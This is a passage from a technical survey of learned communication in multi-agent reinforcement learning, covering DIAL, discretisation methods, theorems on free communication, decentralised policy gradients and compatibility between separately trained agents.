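A real number can carry far more than one bit, so agents may learn to depend on information that the threshold later removes. The noise in the DRU is meant to prevent this. In the prisoner riddle, agents trained without noise produced messages clustered around zero, where the threshold is least reliable. With σ = 2, the messages split into two groups, one well below zero and one well above. Foerster and colleagues found noise essential for successful training.

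They estimate the capacity of the noisy channel in two ways. The rougher estimate starts from the logistic function, which maps almost all inputs outside a range about 10 wide to values near 0 or 1. They write that if distinct messages have to lie six standard deviations apart, σ = 2 allows "only two bits". But six standard deviations are then 12, which is wider than the range, so even two values barely fit. Two values make one bit, so "two bits" may be a slip. In their fuller analysis, they work out the distribution of received values for each value sent and check which distributions overlap. They find that for σ above 2 the receiver can reliably distinguish only two values, so the channel carries one bit.

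A team needs more noise when its agents could gain more by sending extra information. The researchers varied the length of the multi-step game so that agents could exchange between one and four messages, and compared rewards before and after the threshold replaced the noisy real numbers with bits. One bit is too little to identify a digit, so agents with a single message benefit from packing more information into the real number. With σ = 0.5, their reward after the switch to bits was only about 0.7 of what it had been in training. With four messages, the bits were enough and the reward didn't fall.

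So a team can perform well as a connected network and lose much of that performance when its members run separately. The defence of DIAL holds only if the trained agents work over the narrow channel, which depends on how closely training imitates that channel.

### Other ways to train a channel that carries symbols

Several other methods also send a gradient through a channel that carries discrete messages in use. The Gumbel-softmax method starts from a way of drawing a symbol at random. Take the logarithm of each symbol's probability pₖ, add a random number gₖ from a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution), and choose the symbol with the highest total. This gives each symbol exactly its intended probability, but choosing the highest total has no useful slope. The method replaces the choice with a smooth weighting:

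weight of symbol k = exp((log pₖ + gₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The lower the temperature τ, the closer the weights are to a single choice. If two symbols have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.9, the first symbol is chosen. At τ = 1 the weights are 0.54 and 0.46, which only slightly favor that symbol, and at τ = 0.1 they are 0.81 and 0.19. The receiver gets these weights during training and a single symbol in use.

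A straight-through estimator is cruder. The sender transmits a 0 or 1 even in training, and the backward pass treats the threshold as if it had a slope of 1. For example, if the sender's output is 0.3, the receiver gets a 1, and if the receiver's gradient with respect to that 1 is 0.5, it passes back to the sender's output unchanged.

*An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues, 2022) compared these methods with the DRU and two hybrids. In the table, x is the sender's output, and "threshold" means 1 for values above zero and 0 otherwise.

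| Method | Message in training | Slope in the backward pass | Message in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRU | logistic(x + noise) | that of logistic(x + noise) | threshold of x |
| Straight-through | threshold of x | 1 | threshold of x |
| Gumbel-softmax | smooth weighting | that of the weighting | sampled bit |
| Straight-through DRU | threshold of x + noise | that of logistic(x + noise) | threshold of x |
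| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | sampled bit | that of the weighting | sampled bit |

From the start of training, agents using the three straight-through methods exchange only bits, so the team never runs as a network joined by continuous messages. Only the backward pass treats the team as one, using slopes that the threshold doesn't have.

The researchers used DIAL throughout, with separate networks for messages and actions, and trained each method five times. In the matching game, each agent receives a number, broadcasts one message and then states whether all the agents received the same number. The reward is the number of agents that answer correctly. The simple version has three agents and four possible numbers, and the complex one has five agents and 256 numbers. An error-correction version has ten agents and two numbers, and the channel has a 50% chance of flipping one random bit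 of a message. In the speaker-listener task, one agent sees which of three landmarks is the target and another has to go there. Scores closer to zero are better.

Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues (2023) added harder tasks and a version of DIAL called COMA-DIAL in *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation*. COMA-DIAL trains actions using a central critic, a network that estimates the value of the whole team's actions. The table gives average scores near the end of training.

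| Task | DRU | Straight-through | Gumbel-softmax | Straight-through DRU | Straight-through Gumbel-softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching (maximum 3) | 2.92 | 3.00 | 2.69 | 2.94 | 2.91 |
| Complex matching (maximum 5) | 4.60 | 4.97 | 4.59 | 4.67 | 4.76 |
| Error correction (maximum 10) | 9.90 | 5.14 | 9.89 | 9.91 | 9.84 |
| Speaker-listener, DIAL | −22.3 | −32.2 | −21.5 | −30.0 | −24.2 |
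| Speaker-listener, COMA-DIAL | −13.1 | −23.5 | −14.1 | −13.3 | −15.2 |

The plain straight-through method learned the complex matching game fastest, coming close to the maximum score after about 5,000 training iterations. The other methods began to improve only after 15,000, because noise obscured their messages until the senders' outputs had grown large enough. But when the channel flipped bits, the straight-through method scored 5.14 out of 10, about the same as guessing, and its agents sent identical messages for both numbers. The researchers suggest that noise in the other methods helps agents try out different codes, including codes that survive errors.

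Vanneste and colleagues concluded in 2022 that no method was best everywhere, but in 2023 they recommended the straight-through DRU as the only method that never failed. Their main evidence is a task with one speaker and several listeners, where the straight-through DRU scored −19.5. The original DRU scored −29.3, close to the −30 that agents can reach without communication. But the recommendation depends partly on the training algorithm. On the ordinary speaker-listener task with plain DIAL, the straight-through DRU scored −30.0, well below the original's −22.3, and its results varied widely between runs.

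Newer methods are designed to match training more closely to use and to fit more information into each message. *VQEL* (2025) proposes a method that, unlike Gumbel-softmax, keeps messages discrete throughout training. *CtD* (2026) points out that a Gumbel-softmax word holds only one concept, while rounding each number in a vector lets even short messages carry much more information.

*Learning what to say and how precisely* (Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues, 2025) extends a 2020 method that gives an unbiased gradient through a truly discrete channel. The sender and receiver use the same random number. Suppose the sender's signal is 0.60, the random number is 0.05, and the channel divides the number line into intervals of width 0.25. The sender adds the two numbers to get 0.65 and transmits only a whole number, the index of the interval from 0.50 to 0.75. The receiver takes the middle of that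 interval, 0.625, and subtracts the same 0.05 to get 0.575. With a random number of −0.08, it would get 0.705. Over many random numbers, the result behaves exactly like the original signal plus independent noise of at most 0.125 either way, so the slope from signal to reconstruction is 1.

The method also penalises long messages. In a small test in which a speaker told a listener where to go, the speaker used an average of 0.25 bits for a goal that came up in 51.5% of episodes and about 16 bits for one that came up in 0.3%. When Kapoor and colleagues added the method to four existing designs, it cut the number of bits at least tenfold, usually without loss of performance. In a hard pursuit task, two of the designs had success rates more than 155% and 75% higher than with fixed-precision straight-through messages. However, each design had only five runs, results on the hardest tasks varied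 widely, and the straight-through version performed comparably in a few cases.

Farooq and Iqbal's agents share a learned codebook of 16 vectors. A sender finds the vector closest to its output and transmits only that vector's number, which takes four bits. A gate controls whether it sends anything. Training uses a straight-through gradient. These agents succeeded in 38.8% of episodes, using about 800 bits per episode. Agents that always communicated succeeded in 35.2% and used 2,800 bits, while agents that never communicated succeeded in 13.8%.

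These results weaken any sharp distinction between continuous and discrete messages during execution. Kapoor and colleagues note that the usual "continuous" message is a vector of 32-bit numbers, which is itself a finite string of bits. When trained agents run on separate machines, the difference between CommNet's messages and DIAL's is how much information they can carry.

### A code written by one optimiser

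A critic can say that the trained agents are still parts of one network even when they run apart, now connected by a channel that carries less information. A single optimiser adjusted the sender and the receiver together, and a bit sent between them has meaning only because their weights fit each other.

The most successful systems partly support this objection. Foerster and colleagues' best agents were copies of one set of weights. Mordatch and Abbeel (2018), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, also gave all their agents the same policy and made the simulated world differentiable. In the junction example, a gradient would then reach A even through the effect of its driving on B. Some methods also require agents to share components after training. Farooq and Iqbal's agents need the same codebook, and Kapoor and colleagues' agents need random number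 generators that stay synchronised, which the researchers call a key constraint in practice.

A common origin doesn't make two agents one. If one engineer wrote the rules for both cars at the junction, they would still be two cars, each steering by what it can see. The shared codebook and random numbers don't change this, because they contain nothing about what another agent is currently observing, which an agent can learn only from a message.

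A more direct reply comes from the riddle with three prisoners, where RIAL agents with separate weights also reached an optimal policy, although no gradient passed between them. Two teams could therefore follow the same policy when they run, even if only one was trained by a single optimiser. Counting that team as one agent and the other as three would classify them only by how they were trained. This reply applies only to tasks that separate learners can solve, and they could not solve the riddle with four prisoners.

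The objection is right that the agents depend on each other's code. In *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, including two of DIAL's inventors, tried to confine this dependence to one stage of training. In their maze, a sender knows which of two exits is correct but can tell the receiver only from a working phone booth. The agents first learn to find the booths, using a method designed to leave them with no preference among messages, and only then use DIAL to agree on a code. Lo and colleagues expect agents from the first stage to adapt more easily if, say, the booths began to invert every message. They also expect such agents to cooperate better with unfamiliar partners, but they did not test this.

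## The view that shared reward and free information unite a team

A third view, from planning theory, predates CommNet and DIAL. It holds that a team faces the same decision problem as a single agent if its members share one reward and can tell each other everything without penalty. On this view, it doesn't matter how the members learned their policies or whether gradients passed between them.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues based their claim that CommNet is one model on the shared reward alone, but the junction example shows that a shared reward isn't enough. Without a radio, the two cars share a reward but do worse than a single controller that sees both. A free one-bit message lets them do as well as that controller. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, proved that free communication has the same effect for every team that meets certain conditions.

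### Why free messages make a team equivalent to one agent

Pynadath and Tambe add messages to the Dec-POMDP by splitting each time step in two. Each agent first observes and sends a message, then acts only after receiving the others' messages. The team's reward is a reward for its actions minus any penalty for its messages. They deliberately define a team minimally, requiring only that its members share this reward and have no private goals.

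The proofs rely on four conditions:

- messages arrive within the same time step and without errors
- each agent has enough different messages to report any observation it could make
- messages cost nothing
- the agents remember everything they observe and receive, and all of them know the model and know that the others know it

Theorem 2 in the paper states that no communication policy is better than sending one's full observation at every step. The proof shows that a team using this policy can imitate any rival team that communicates differently, for example by sending summaries, keeping quiet or lying. Each agent in the full-communication team knows all the first observations, so it can work out which messages the rival agents would have sent. It can then reconstruct what its counterpart in the rival team would have known, and take the action that the counterpart would have taken. It does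 the same at each later step, starting from the histories it has already reconstructed. The two teams therefore act identically throughout, and since messages are free, they earn the same reward.

Theorem 3 uses this result to turn the team's problem into a POMDP for one agent. The states, transition probabilities and rewards stay the same. The single agent's observation is the list of all team members' observations, and its action is the list of all their actions. A policy for this agent maps each history of observation lists to an action list. Under full communication, every team member holds that history. Each member can therefore compute the whole action list and carry out its own entry, so the team behaves as the single agent would.

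The reduction also makes planning easier in the worst case. Pynadath and Tambe consider whether a team can earn at least a given total reward within a given number of steps. Without communication, this question is NEXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. With free communication, it is PSPACE-complete, as it is for a single-agent POMDP. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If the team's combined observations also reveal the exact state, the question is in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time.

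The equivalence is between the best policies available to the team and to the single agent, so it doesn't guarantee that a real team will find an optimal policy. The members also have to settle on the same one. In the XOR game, two agents succeed by choosing different actions, so two pairs of actions are equally good. Even agents who know everything can fail if each plans for a different pair.

A critic could also object that the criterion is too broad. Pynadath and Tambe show that if every agent can observe the full state by itself, the team's problem reduces to a single agent's problem whether or not the agents communicate. Two robots that share a reward and see everything would then count as one decision-maker even if they never exchanged a message. A defender can accept this, because the claim is about the problem the robots face, not about whether they are one machine.

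### How far CommNet and DIAL meet the conditions

CommNet comes close to being a team with shared reward and free information. Its agents share a reward and are not penalized for sending messages, and in the version that averages messages several times before each action, they receive the messages before they act. Segol and Lipman's result implies that these averaged messages can carry every agent's observation if the network is wide enough. In the local version, agents receive nothing directly from those out of range.

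DIAL's messages are also free, but they arrive one step late and may hold only one bit. Even with a wide channel, the delay would mean that each agent knows everyone's past observations but only its own current one. In the prisoner riddle, only the prisoner in the room can see the switch.

The conditions are sufficient for equivalence but not always necessary. In DIAL's multi-step digit game, the bits arrive late and can't describe an image, but the agents receive enough of them to identify a digit before they have to answer. DIAL with shared weights reached optimal performance there, so a single controller that saw both images could not have done better.

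On this view, a channel must deliver the relevant information before the agents need it. A RIAL team with a free, fast and wide channel would face a single agent's problem, even though no gradient passes between its members. Learning through a common gradient would not give a DIAL team a single agent's problem if the team needed more bits than its channel could carry.

### When messages cost something

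Suppose each honk at the junction adds c points to the team's penalty and silence adds nothing. A should then honk only when it is near, since B can infer from silence that A is far. A honks half the time, so the average penalty is 0.25 + c/2. At c = 0.1 that is 0.30, slightly worse than a single controller's 0.25. Once c exceeds 0.5, the cars do better without the horn, and their penalty returns to 0.5. The team's disadvantage compared with a single controller thus grows with the penalty per message until the agents stop communicating.

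Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, studied teams that lose reward when they send messages. This penalty can represent bandwidth, the computation needed to compose a message or the risk of revealing information to competitors. In their main example, two robots on a grid try to meet as soon as possible. Each observes its own coordinates but not the other's, and its moves sometimes fail.

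They proved that if the agents' combined observations determine the state and all messages cost the same, no language is better than one whose messages are the agents' observations. Together, the observations reveal everything about the current state, and a shorter message would cost just as much. At each step, an agent only has to choose whether to send its latest observation. The result fails if some messages cost less than others. A robot might then do better to send only one coordinate, or its distance from a landmark that both robots know.

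The robots both know the full state, as a single controller would, only when they exchange their positions. Afterwards their knowledge diverges again. If neither robot's moves and observations affect the other's, each can choose its next action from the last state they shared, its own current position and the time.

Direct communication doesn't make the general planning problem easier when messages carry a penalty. The penalty could be so high that the team does best by never communicating, so any method that solves every case must also solve the case without communication. Pynadath and Tambe likewise found that the problem remains NEXP-complete when they make no assumption about the penalty for messages.

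Even deciding whether to send a single message can be hard. In STEAM, an earlier program for coordinating teams, an agent tells its teammates that the team has reached its goal if the probability that some of them haven't noticed, multiplied by the penalty for the resulting confusion, exceeds the penalty for sending the message. Pynadath and Tambe found that this simple rule tends to make agents send too many messages in a significant range of settings. Their more exact rule compares the team's expected rewards with and without the message over all possible future sequences of states and observations, but the number of these sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps.

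### Separate learners can follow the team's gradient

The equivalence of decision problems doesn't explain how separate agents could learn a good joint policy. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues partly explained this in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (2000) by proving that agents that share a reward and learn separately with the score-function estimator make the same updates as a central program that trains all their policies together.

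The central program needs the derivative of the logarithm of the joint policy with respect to each agent's weights. The joint policy is a product with one factor per agent, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. For the weights wₖ of agent k,

∂/∂wₖ log π(a | h) = ∂/∂wₖ [log π₁(a₁ | h₁) + … + log πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)] = ∂/∂wₖ log πₖ(aₖ | hₖ)

The other terms vanish because they don't contain wₖ. The central program multiplies the remaining derivative by the team's reward. Agent k can do the same using only its own history, its own actions and the shared reward. If the agents learn at the same time, and both procedures start from the same weights and use the same episodes, their updates match at every step, so on average both follow the gradient of the same objective.

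Peshkin and colleagues studied games without messages and left explicit communication for later work. But their argument extends to sampled messages if one treats a message as an action of its sender, as Amato does. In the junction example, the probability that A honks depends only on A's weights, and once A has honked, the probability that B waits depends only on B's. Two manufacturers could therefore keep their networks private and still train the cars along the team's gradient if both received the shared score.

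This argument doesn't apply directly to CommNet, whose messages are numbers computed without a random draw. The receiver's term in the sum therefore also depends on the sender's weights and no longer vanishes. If the sender added random noise to its number, the message could count as a sampled action, and each agent could again use only its own term. The noisy channel would then allow either kind of training.

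Following the team's gradient doesn't guarantee a good result. In one game that Peshkin and colleagues used, agent 1 chooses between a safe branch that pays 5 and a risky one. On the risky branch, both agents pick one of two actions, and they earn 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. If agent 2 picks each action with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, agent 1 can't gain by leaving the safe branch. As long as agent 1 stays there, agent 2's choice doesn't affect the reward, so agent 2 has no reason to become more predictable. A central program that trained the same two policies by the same method could also get stuck at this lower reward. In the experiments, the agents typically moved towards it at first, but all ten runs ended with an average reward close to 10.

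### Why the result does not cover RIAL

RIAL's agents learn Q-values, so the proof doesn't apply to them. Each agent reduces the squared error of its own estimate of future reward, and no sum of those errors equals the team's return. An agent's estimates can become more accurate while the team earns less reward. The estimates also go out of date when a partner changes its behavior, and a small change in them can change which action an agent prefers.

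RIAL's failure with four prisoners is therefore weak evidence against separate learning in general. A soccer experiment by Peshkin and colleagues shows that Q-learning can also fail under central control. Two players on a small grid faced a programmed opponent, and each could see only the adjacent cells and who had the ball. A central Q-learner received both players' observations and chose both players' actions, yet it sometimes settled on a good policy and sometimes on a bad one. Separate score-function learners did considerably better. However, the learners differed in more than whether control was central or separate. The separate learners could also choose actions at random, which the Q-learner's final policy couldn't do, and Q-learning has known problems under partial observation.

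### What the direct gradient adds

If separate learners can follow the team's gradient, the advantage of a differentiable channel must be that training estimates that gradient better. Suppose a sender sends 1 with probability p = 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and the reward equals the bit sent. The expected reward is p, so its true derivative with respect to p is 1.

The score-function estimate is the reward multiplied by the derivative of the log-probability of the bit. It is 1 × 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 when the bit is 1, and 0 when the bit is 0. The mean is 0.6 × 1.67 = 1, which is correct. The variance is 0.6 × 1.67² − 1 ≈ 0.67, so the standard deviation is about 0.82. The sender would need to average about 67 trials to reduce the standard error to 0.1.

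With a differentiable channel, the sender can transmit the number 0.6 itself during training. The reward is then p, and its derivative is 1 on every trial, with no noise.

But the direct derivative is exact only because the reward is linear in the bit. If the reward were (bit − 0.5)², a 0 and a 1 would both earn 0.25, so p would not affect the expected reward and the true derivative would be 0. The direct method would give 2 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.2 on every trial, and more trials would not correct the error. The score-function estimate would still be noisy, but its average would be 0.

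### Agents that learn to send what they see

Separate agents can also avoid the noisy estimate by learning their messages from something other than the reward. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) gave each agent its own network and trained it separately. Each agent compresses its camera image into 128 numbers. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, then turns these numbers into a short string of discrete symbols. The agent broadcasts the string, and a second part of its network chooses actions based on the agent's own image and the messages it receives.

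The autoencoder learns by reducing its reconstruction error, while the action network learns from rewards. A straight-through gradient passes through the discrete step, but only from an agent's own decoder to its own encoder, and no gradient crosses between agents.

The researchers tested the design on three tasks. In the first, two agents each see a photograph from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of object. They exchange messages, and then each names the class of the other's photograph. In the second, both agents earn a reward of 1 if a red door opens before a blue one. In the third, three agents search for a goal. Each agent is rewarded for reaching it, with a bonus if all three do. The table shows average rewards for the first two tasks and the average number of steps for the third, where fewer is better.

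| How agents learn their messages | Photographs, reward | Doors, reward | Search, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| From rewards | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| From rewards, with added incentives to send and use information | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| Autoencoder | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

The agents in the second row are a version of RIAL with separate weights and a policy-gradient method instead of Q-learning. This makes them closer than RIAL to the learners in Peshkin and colleagues' proof, but the exact equivalence doesn't hold because they also rely on learned value estimates. They did little better than agents without messages on the first two tasks and no better on the third, so following roughly the right gradient wasn't enough for them to develop a useful code.

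The autoencoder agents' policy resembles the one that Pynadath and Tambe proved optimal for free communication, since each agent reports what it sees as well as its channel allows. The channel is still far too narrow for a complete report. In the door task, agents had only 1,024 possible messages, each ten bits long. When Lin and colleagues also trained the messages with rewards, performance fell on the first two tasks and stayed about the same on the third. They suggest that conflicting updates made learning harder. They also warn that their method may fail when agents must choose what to report, as they would if messages were penalized. All their agents use the same architecture and reconstruction loss.

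These agents show that a team can communicate usefully in discrete messages without passing gradients between agents. The table below classifies them and the other designs by how the team is trained (rows) and what messages its agents exchange after training (columns).

| | Continuous messages in use | Discrete messages in use |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-agent gradient | CommNet | DIAL |
| No cross-agent gradient | Language models that exchange hidden states without training for it | RIAL; Lin and colleagues' autoencoder agents |

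A team's place in this table doesn't determine whether it faces the same problem as a single agent. A team in any of the four cells could have a shared reward and a channel that delivers all the information it needs, or it could lack one or both.

### Where the three views differ

The views predict different results when a newcomer replaces a member of a trained team. If a cross-agent gradient makes agents one network, the replacement should hurt performance more in CommNet and DIAL teams than in teams whose members learned separately. If agents are separate whenever they run apart, the loss should depend on whether the newcomer knows the team's code, and a private code learned through RIAL should cause as much trouble as one learned through DIAL. The theorems on free communication suggest a way to avoid the problem. Agents that send plain observations in an agreed format need no private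 code, so a newcomer that knows the format and the team's policy should be able to take part.

The views disagree more when agents have conflicting interests. The proof that full communication is optimal requires a shared reward, because a sender with its own goals may gain by lying or keeping quiet. On the planning view, a team therefore stops being equivalent to one decision-maker as soon as its members' rewards conflict. But if the receiver's errors still train the sender through a differentiable channel, the sender may learn to inform the receiver even when doing so lowers its own reward. One would expect this on the single-network view, since a layer in a network has no interests of its own. Those who define agents by how they run would consider the two separate whether or not their rewards conflict.

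The views also differ on whether people should expect to understand the messages. If a message is just another hidden layer, there is little reason for it to be readable. But the planning results imply that a team with free communication could send its observations in plain form without losing any reward. An unreadable code would then result from how the team learned or from a channel too narrow for plain reports.

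Arguments for the single-network view lead to different conclusions about language models that exchange hidden states without joint training. No gradient has passed between the models, so they would count as several agents under a test based on shared training. Lazaridou and Baroni's argument also rests on access to another agent's internal states, and by that test the models come close to being one network. On the planning view, the answer depends on whether the models pursue the same objective and whether the hidden states give each model everything it needs to know.

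## Whether the parts work with new partners or separate interests

If a team with a differentiable channel is one network cut into pieces, the pieces should fail when combined with pieces of another network, and they should depend on a single reward. In 2020, Lazaridou and Baroni complained that researchers rarely tested the first point. In the vast majority of simulations, researchers tested agents only with their training partners. Such a test can't distinguish a general ability to communicate from what Lazaridou and Baroni called "how well they overfit their interlocutors".

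The example of two cars with a radio shows why a car can fail with a new partner. When A is near, it sends m = 2w, and B brakes with force y = vm. The right force is 1, so any two weights with w × v = 0.5 work. One pair of cars might learn w = 0.5 and v = 1, and another pair w = −0.25 and v = −2. If the first pair's A meets the second pair's B, the message is 1 and the braking force is −2, so B accelerates.

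Cars with horns have the same problem. If a honk means "near" in one pair and "far" in another, a mixed pair collides whenever both cars are near, and B waits needlessly whenever only B is near. The average penalty is 2.75, compared with 0.25 for a matched pair and 0.5 for cars without horns. These cars could have learned their codes by REINFORCE, with no gradient passing between them. So if an agent fails with a new partner, we can conclude that the two lack a common code, but not that each was part of a single network.

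### Training with many partners

Changing an agent's partners during training can make its code less private. Tieleman, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019) tried this with autoencoders in *Shaping representation through communication*. They trained communities of image encoders and decoders, each with its own weights. At each training step, they picked one encoder and one decoder at random and passed the reconstruction error back through both. The experiment uses the same kind of channel as CommNet, but it isn't reinforcement learning, because nothing acts or earns rewards.

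A community of 16 encoders and 16 decoders has 256 possible pairs, and training eventually covers all of them. Gradients from every decoder reach every encoder, yet each encoder learns to work with any of the decoders. Whether a part can work with different partners therefore depends on how many it had in training, not on whether gradients passed between them.

Each encoder's vectors still had some distinctive features. Tieleman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess which encoder had produced a vector. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on photographs of 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100).

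| Encoders in the community | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| MNIST | 84 | 37 | 19 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On digits, large communities came close to a common code. On photographs, every vector in effect identified the encoder that produced it, so a decoder could learn a separate way of reading each encoder's vectors. Such a decoder might fail with a new encoder, but the experiment didn't test this. The researchers added a penalty to discourage encoders from producing vectors that identify them.

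Evidence on the benefits of larger communities is mixed. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) describes the effect that Tieleman and colleagues found as small but consistent, and suggests that other studies missed such effects because all their agents were alike. According to *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), larger groups developed more systematic codes when agents alternated between sending and receiving. These findings concern the structure of the codes, not how well agents communicate with new partners.

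Private codes also develop in reinforcement learning without central training. In *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Goldstone (2020) varied who could talk to whom in communities with decentralised learning. Well-connected communities converged on shared codes, while local "dialects" could form in poorly connected ones. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a similar result from 2019, in which two agents alone would have developed different codes, but adding a third was enough for the community to share one.

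### Vehicles that share features

Connected vehicles will meet unfamiliar partners in practice, because different companies build them. A car can extend its view by receiving data from other cars and from roadside sensors. The sender can transmit either its list of detected objects or features, which are internal values of its detection network. Features are continuous messages, much like CommNet's hidden states. The networks learn from labelled scenes, without rewards, so these experiments also concern only the communication channel.

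Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Domain Gap for Multi-Agent Perception*, tested what happens when the senders' networks differ from the receiver's. The table gives the receiving car's average detection precision in simulated traffic, in per cent. A detected box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least 70% of the area or volume that the two cover together.

| What the receiver uses | Same network in all agents | Senders have another version of the network | Senders have another type of network |
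|---|---|---|---|
| Its own sensors only | 40.2 | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| Lists of detected objects | 60.2 | 51.7 | 52.8 |
| Features | 71.2 | 26.7 | 34.5 |
| Features, after further training on mixed networks | 71.2 | 48.6 | 64.8 |
| Features, with an adapter | 73.4 | 57.6 | 73.3 |

Receiving features from unfamiliar networks was worse than receiving no messages, as in the horn example. Each sender's network did well when all the agents used it, so the problem was the mismatch between networks. Some of the mismatch was in the size of the feature maps. The networks could also use opposite codes. When Xu and colleagues compared two common types of network, one had low values where there were objects and the other had high values.

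The adapter resizes incoming features and converts them to the receiver's own patterns. It learns from detection errors and from a classifier trained to distinguish converted features from the receiver's own. It doesn't need the sender's weights, so companies can keep their networks private. Xu and colleagues tested it with senders whose networks were of the same types as those in its training but had different weights. An adapter can therefore learn to convert features from a family of similar networks instead of from a single partner.

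Even networks of the same design can be incompatible if they are trained separately. For *HyDRA*, Song, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained two networks with the same architecture on the same recordings from real vehicles and roadside units, one jointly with the receiver and one apart from it. To measure compatibility, the receiver decodes a sender's features with its own network and compares the objects it finds with the sender's list. The jointly trained sender's score never fell below 0.246. The separately trained sender scored close to zero, about as low as senders with different architectures, and stayed at or below 0.166 when the researchers repeated its training from two other random starting points.

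When the receiver had one jointly trained partner and two separately trained ones, using features from all three gave an average precision of 36.4% at a 50% overlap threshold, while using object lists gave 41.3%. Song and colleagues' system, which uses features from compatible partners and object lists from the rest, reached 47.7%. However, the separately trained network had also learned to detect objects alone. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this difference from that of a separate training run, so either could explain the incompatibility.

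These results support the prediction from the theorems on free communication that plain reports in an agreed format still work with a new partner. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, object lists always helped, but they helped less when the networks differed, probably in part because networks differ in how they estimate their own confidence. Lists also omit detail, so matched partners do better with features.

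Newer work has not solved the problem. *HeteroPROMPT* (2026) states that nobody has yet developed a single fusion network with fixed weights for the variety of sensors and models found in practice. *CoDS* (2025) warns that forcing one network's features into another's pattern loses information, and *You Share Beliefs, I Adapt* (2025) criticises earlier adapters because they need training in advance and can't adjust flexibly to new agents. Another approach is to retrain the newcomer's encoder, but *Faster-HEAL* (2026) points out that this raises privacy concerns. Song and colleagues' compatibility check needs no training and takes 9.4 milliseconds per agent per frame, for at most ten frames. However, all agents' features must still have the same dimensions.

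### Copies that join and leave

Teams can cope more easily with a change in size. *Learning When to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2019) introduces IC3Net, an extension of CommNet. IC3Net keeps CommNet's averaging, so cars can enter and leave a junction without changing the weights. In CommNet's lever game, the agents even changed partners every round.

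This flexibility counts against a strict reading of the single-network view, since engineers can't usually add or remove parts of a network while it runs. But it doesn't show that the agents can work with unfamiliar partners, because all the agents in these systems have the same weights, so a new agent already uses the same communication code.

### Agents with rewards of their own

The IC3Net paper, which Sukhbaatar co-wrote after helping to design CommNet, no longer describes the team as a single network. According to the paper, that approach requires one loss for the whole team, which rules out different rewards for different agents. IC3Net is instead described as one large network per agent. These networks share weights, and each takes in every agent's observations but controls only one agent and learns from that agent's reward. The paper acknowledges that this changes the program little,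 since it can still run everything as one network. If two agents earn r₁ and r₂, CommNet trains both agents' actions on the average of the two, while IC3Net trains agent 1's actions on r₁ and agent 2's on r₂.

Each agent also has a gate gₖ that is 1 if it broadcasts its hidden state hₖ and 0 if it doesn't. When J agents are present, agent j receives

cⱼ = C × (sum of gₖhₖ over the other agents) / (J − 1)

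where C is a learned matrix. The gate is a sampled yes-or-no choice, so agents learn to use it through REINFORCE. The derivative of cⱼ with respect to hₖ contains the factor gₖ. A closed gate therefore blocks the message and also the gradient that would have come back through it.

Singh and colleagues kept all the gates open in their traffic junction experiment, so it shows the effect of individual rewards alone. The cars could see only their own positions. CommNet and IC3Net both succeeded in 93.0% of episodes on the easy map. On the medium map CommNet succeeded in 54.3% and IC3Net in 89.3%, and on the hard map CommNet succeeded in 50.2% and IC3Net in 72.4%. The researchers attribute the gain to better credit assignment, since a team average doesn't isolate what each car's action contributed. However, among cars that couldn't communicate, those with a shared reward did better on the hard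 map, succeeding in 47.0% of episodes compared with 35.0% for those with individual rewards.

So a team can train through a common channel without a shared reward, but the cars at the junction had little reason to mislead each other. To create a conflict, Singh and colleagues used a game in which predators with limited vision search a grid for a stationary prey. Each predator loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the prey and then gains a reward at every step. In the cooperative version this reward grows with the number of predators at the prey, and in the competitive version they divide it. The prey earns 0.05 per step until a predator reaches it, and its only real choice is whether to broadcast a hidden state that could reveal its location.

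The prey learned to keep its gate almost always closed in every version of the game, while cooperative predators kept theirs open. Competitive predators rarely communicated, and they stopped once they had reached the prey. The prey shared its weights with the predators and trained alongside them. This slowed its learning in the cooperative version, where it communicated at first, because the same weights were also being trained to keep the predators' gates open.

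The prey and the predators could therefore count as one model in how they run and learn, but not in their goals. This result depends on the gate, which lets the prey's own reward determine whether it communicates. A CommNet agent has no gate, so it broadcasts its hidden state whether or not this helps it.

### Whose loss trains a message

When a gate is open, the receivers' errors help determine what the message contains. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control* (Chu, Chinchali and Katti, 2020) analysed this in NeurComm, a system for traffic lights and lines of vehicles. Each agent has its own weights and sends its neighbours its state, latest action probabilities and hidden state. The neighbours include what they receive in their own hidden states, so information spreads one link further at each step.

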